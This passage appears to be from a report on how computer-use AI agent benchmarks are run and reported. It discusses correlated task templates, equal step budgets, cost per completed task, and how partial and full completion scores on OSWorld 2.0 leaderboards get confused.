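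Bechard and colleagues note that choosing the better of the two agents for each task would have raised completion to 89.1 percent, which they call the ceiling for combining the interfaces. Part of that gain may be luck, because running the same agent twice and keeping the better result would also raise the score. Separating luck from the benefit of combining interfaces would require running each agent several times.

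#### Tasks from one template

Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, but the 330 ServiceNow tasks come from 33 templates with ten variants each. The ten tasks about acting as another user all come from one template, and the terminal agents failed all of them for the same reason, so these failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

If each template has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of independent tasks is effectively

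n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The results of the terminal agent with Claude Opus 4.6 imply a correlation of roughly 0.3. At that correlation, 330 tasks provide about as much information as 89 independent ones, and the standard error of that agent's score is about 4.3 points instead of 2.2. A simple remedy is to draw whole templates at random, with replacement, many times and measure how much the difference between the agents varies.

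Bechard and colleagues' comparison of task categories doesn't adjust for repeated tasks and templates. They found clear differences between browser and terminal agents in 7 of 18 categories, using McNemar's test on the combined results of four models. Each task could therefore count four times, and each template up to forty. Running 18 tests would also produce about one apparent difference by chance. The result for acting as another user is still convincing because its cause is known, but the weaker results are less certain.

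Templates can also be used to measure consistency. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 78.7 percent of the variants on average, but it completed all ten variants for only 40.6 percent of the templates. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 73.3 and 9.1 percent. This measure differs from pass^10 on a single task because the records and values change between attempts. It may be closer to what a company needs, since employees rarely process the same invoice twice.

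#### Equal budgets and cost

A step limit is fair only if a step means the same thing for both agents, and some harnesses let an agent send several actions at once. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 could send actions in batches, while Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7 percent and Opus 4.7 had 20.3 percent. With the same set-ups and 500 steps, the scores were 49.5 and 49.1 percent. The 150-step scores alone would make GPT-5.5 look more than twice as good.

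Testing agents at several limits and reporting the cost at each is more informative. A more expensive run doesn't always complete more tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning cost about $2,410 for the whole benchmark and completed 8.3 percent of the tasks. At medium reasoning, it cost about $1,550 and completed 9.3 percent. That difference is a single task. The extra spending raised the partial score from 33.9 to 41.5 percent, but there is no sign that it helped the agent complete more tasks.

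The cost per completed task is the average cost divided by the success rate. In Bechard and colleagues' study, it was $4.97 for the browser agent with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.55 for the terminal agent. Neither figure includes the cost of finding and repairing failed work, which could easily be larger.

The agents should also start with the same knowledge. When Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent keep notes from one task to the next, its average cost on ServiceNow fell by 43.7 percent and its success rate rose by 3.4 points. An agent that stays in one job could realistically keep such notes, but its results then depend on the order of the tasks. Comparing it with an agent that starts each task without notes measures the effect of the notes as well as the difference between the agents.

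Cost also limits how often researchers can repeat a test. One pass through Bechard and colleagues' whole study cost about $8,650, mostly for browser agents, so they repeated only two parts, three times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.4 points on ServiceNow with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.9 to 2.2 points on GitLab with GPT-5.4. Repeating a sample of the tasks is a reasonable compromise when a full repeat is too expensive.

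### How quickly scores go out of date

Progress can be hard to follow from month to month, as with the general desktop benchmark *OSWorld 2.0*. Its tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* reported a completion rate of 20.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the best result as of June 2026. The same model scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older OSWorld benchmark with much shorter tasks, so a result labelled only "OSWorld" can be very misleading.

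A few weeks later, OpenAI reported 62.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tracking site Steel.dev, in its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of 10 July 2026, identifies this as a partial score and notes that OpenAI hadn't published the full completion rate. Compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 percent, it is an improvement of 7.8 points. Comparing it with the full completion rate of 20.6 percent would wrongly suggest that performance had tripled.

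| Date | System | Full completion | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's builders |
| By 10 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | 62.6% | OpenAI |
| Later in 2026 | Best in each column | 32.0%, Muse Spark 1.3 | Above 75% | Steel.dev |

The last row comes from a later version of the Steel.dev page. The best full completion rate in that version is 32.0 percent, so any *OSWorld 2.0* score between 60 and 80 percent from that period is almost certainly a partial score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids confusing the two measures by charting only full completion and keeping partial scores in a separate column of its data.

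The rise from 20.6 to 32.0 percent is probably partly real progress, but it isn't a direct comparison of models. Steel.dev warns that its entries mix different benchmark releases, step limits and graders, and combine results from the builders, vendors and other groups. How an agent sends its actions also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5 percent of the tasks when it sent one action at a time and 20.6 percent when it could send several.

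*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) changes more of the set-up. Unlike most official baselines, its agent can use a command line as well as the screen. The model Qwen3.7-Plus does the task, plays the user and judges the parts that ordinary code can't check. Such a result can show what a better harness achieves, but it shouldn't be ranked with those of screen-only agents unless the table marks the difference.

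Leaderboards can also go out of date. Yutori noted on 3 September 2026 that the benchmark's official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June. Because a score alone doesn't show how old it is, anyone publishing one should give the date of the run, the exact model, the benchmark release, the harness and the step limit, and state whether the score measures full or partial completion.

The same caution applies to the business benchmarks. SaaS-Bench's 3.8 percent dates from May 2026, and SCUBA's published scores are for models from 2025. Both predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a company could not use either to predict the performance of an agent it bought in December 2026.
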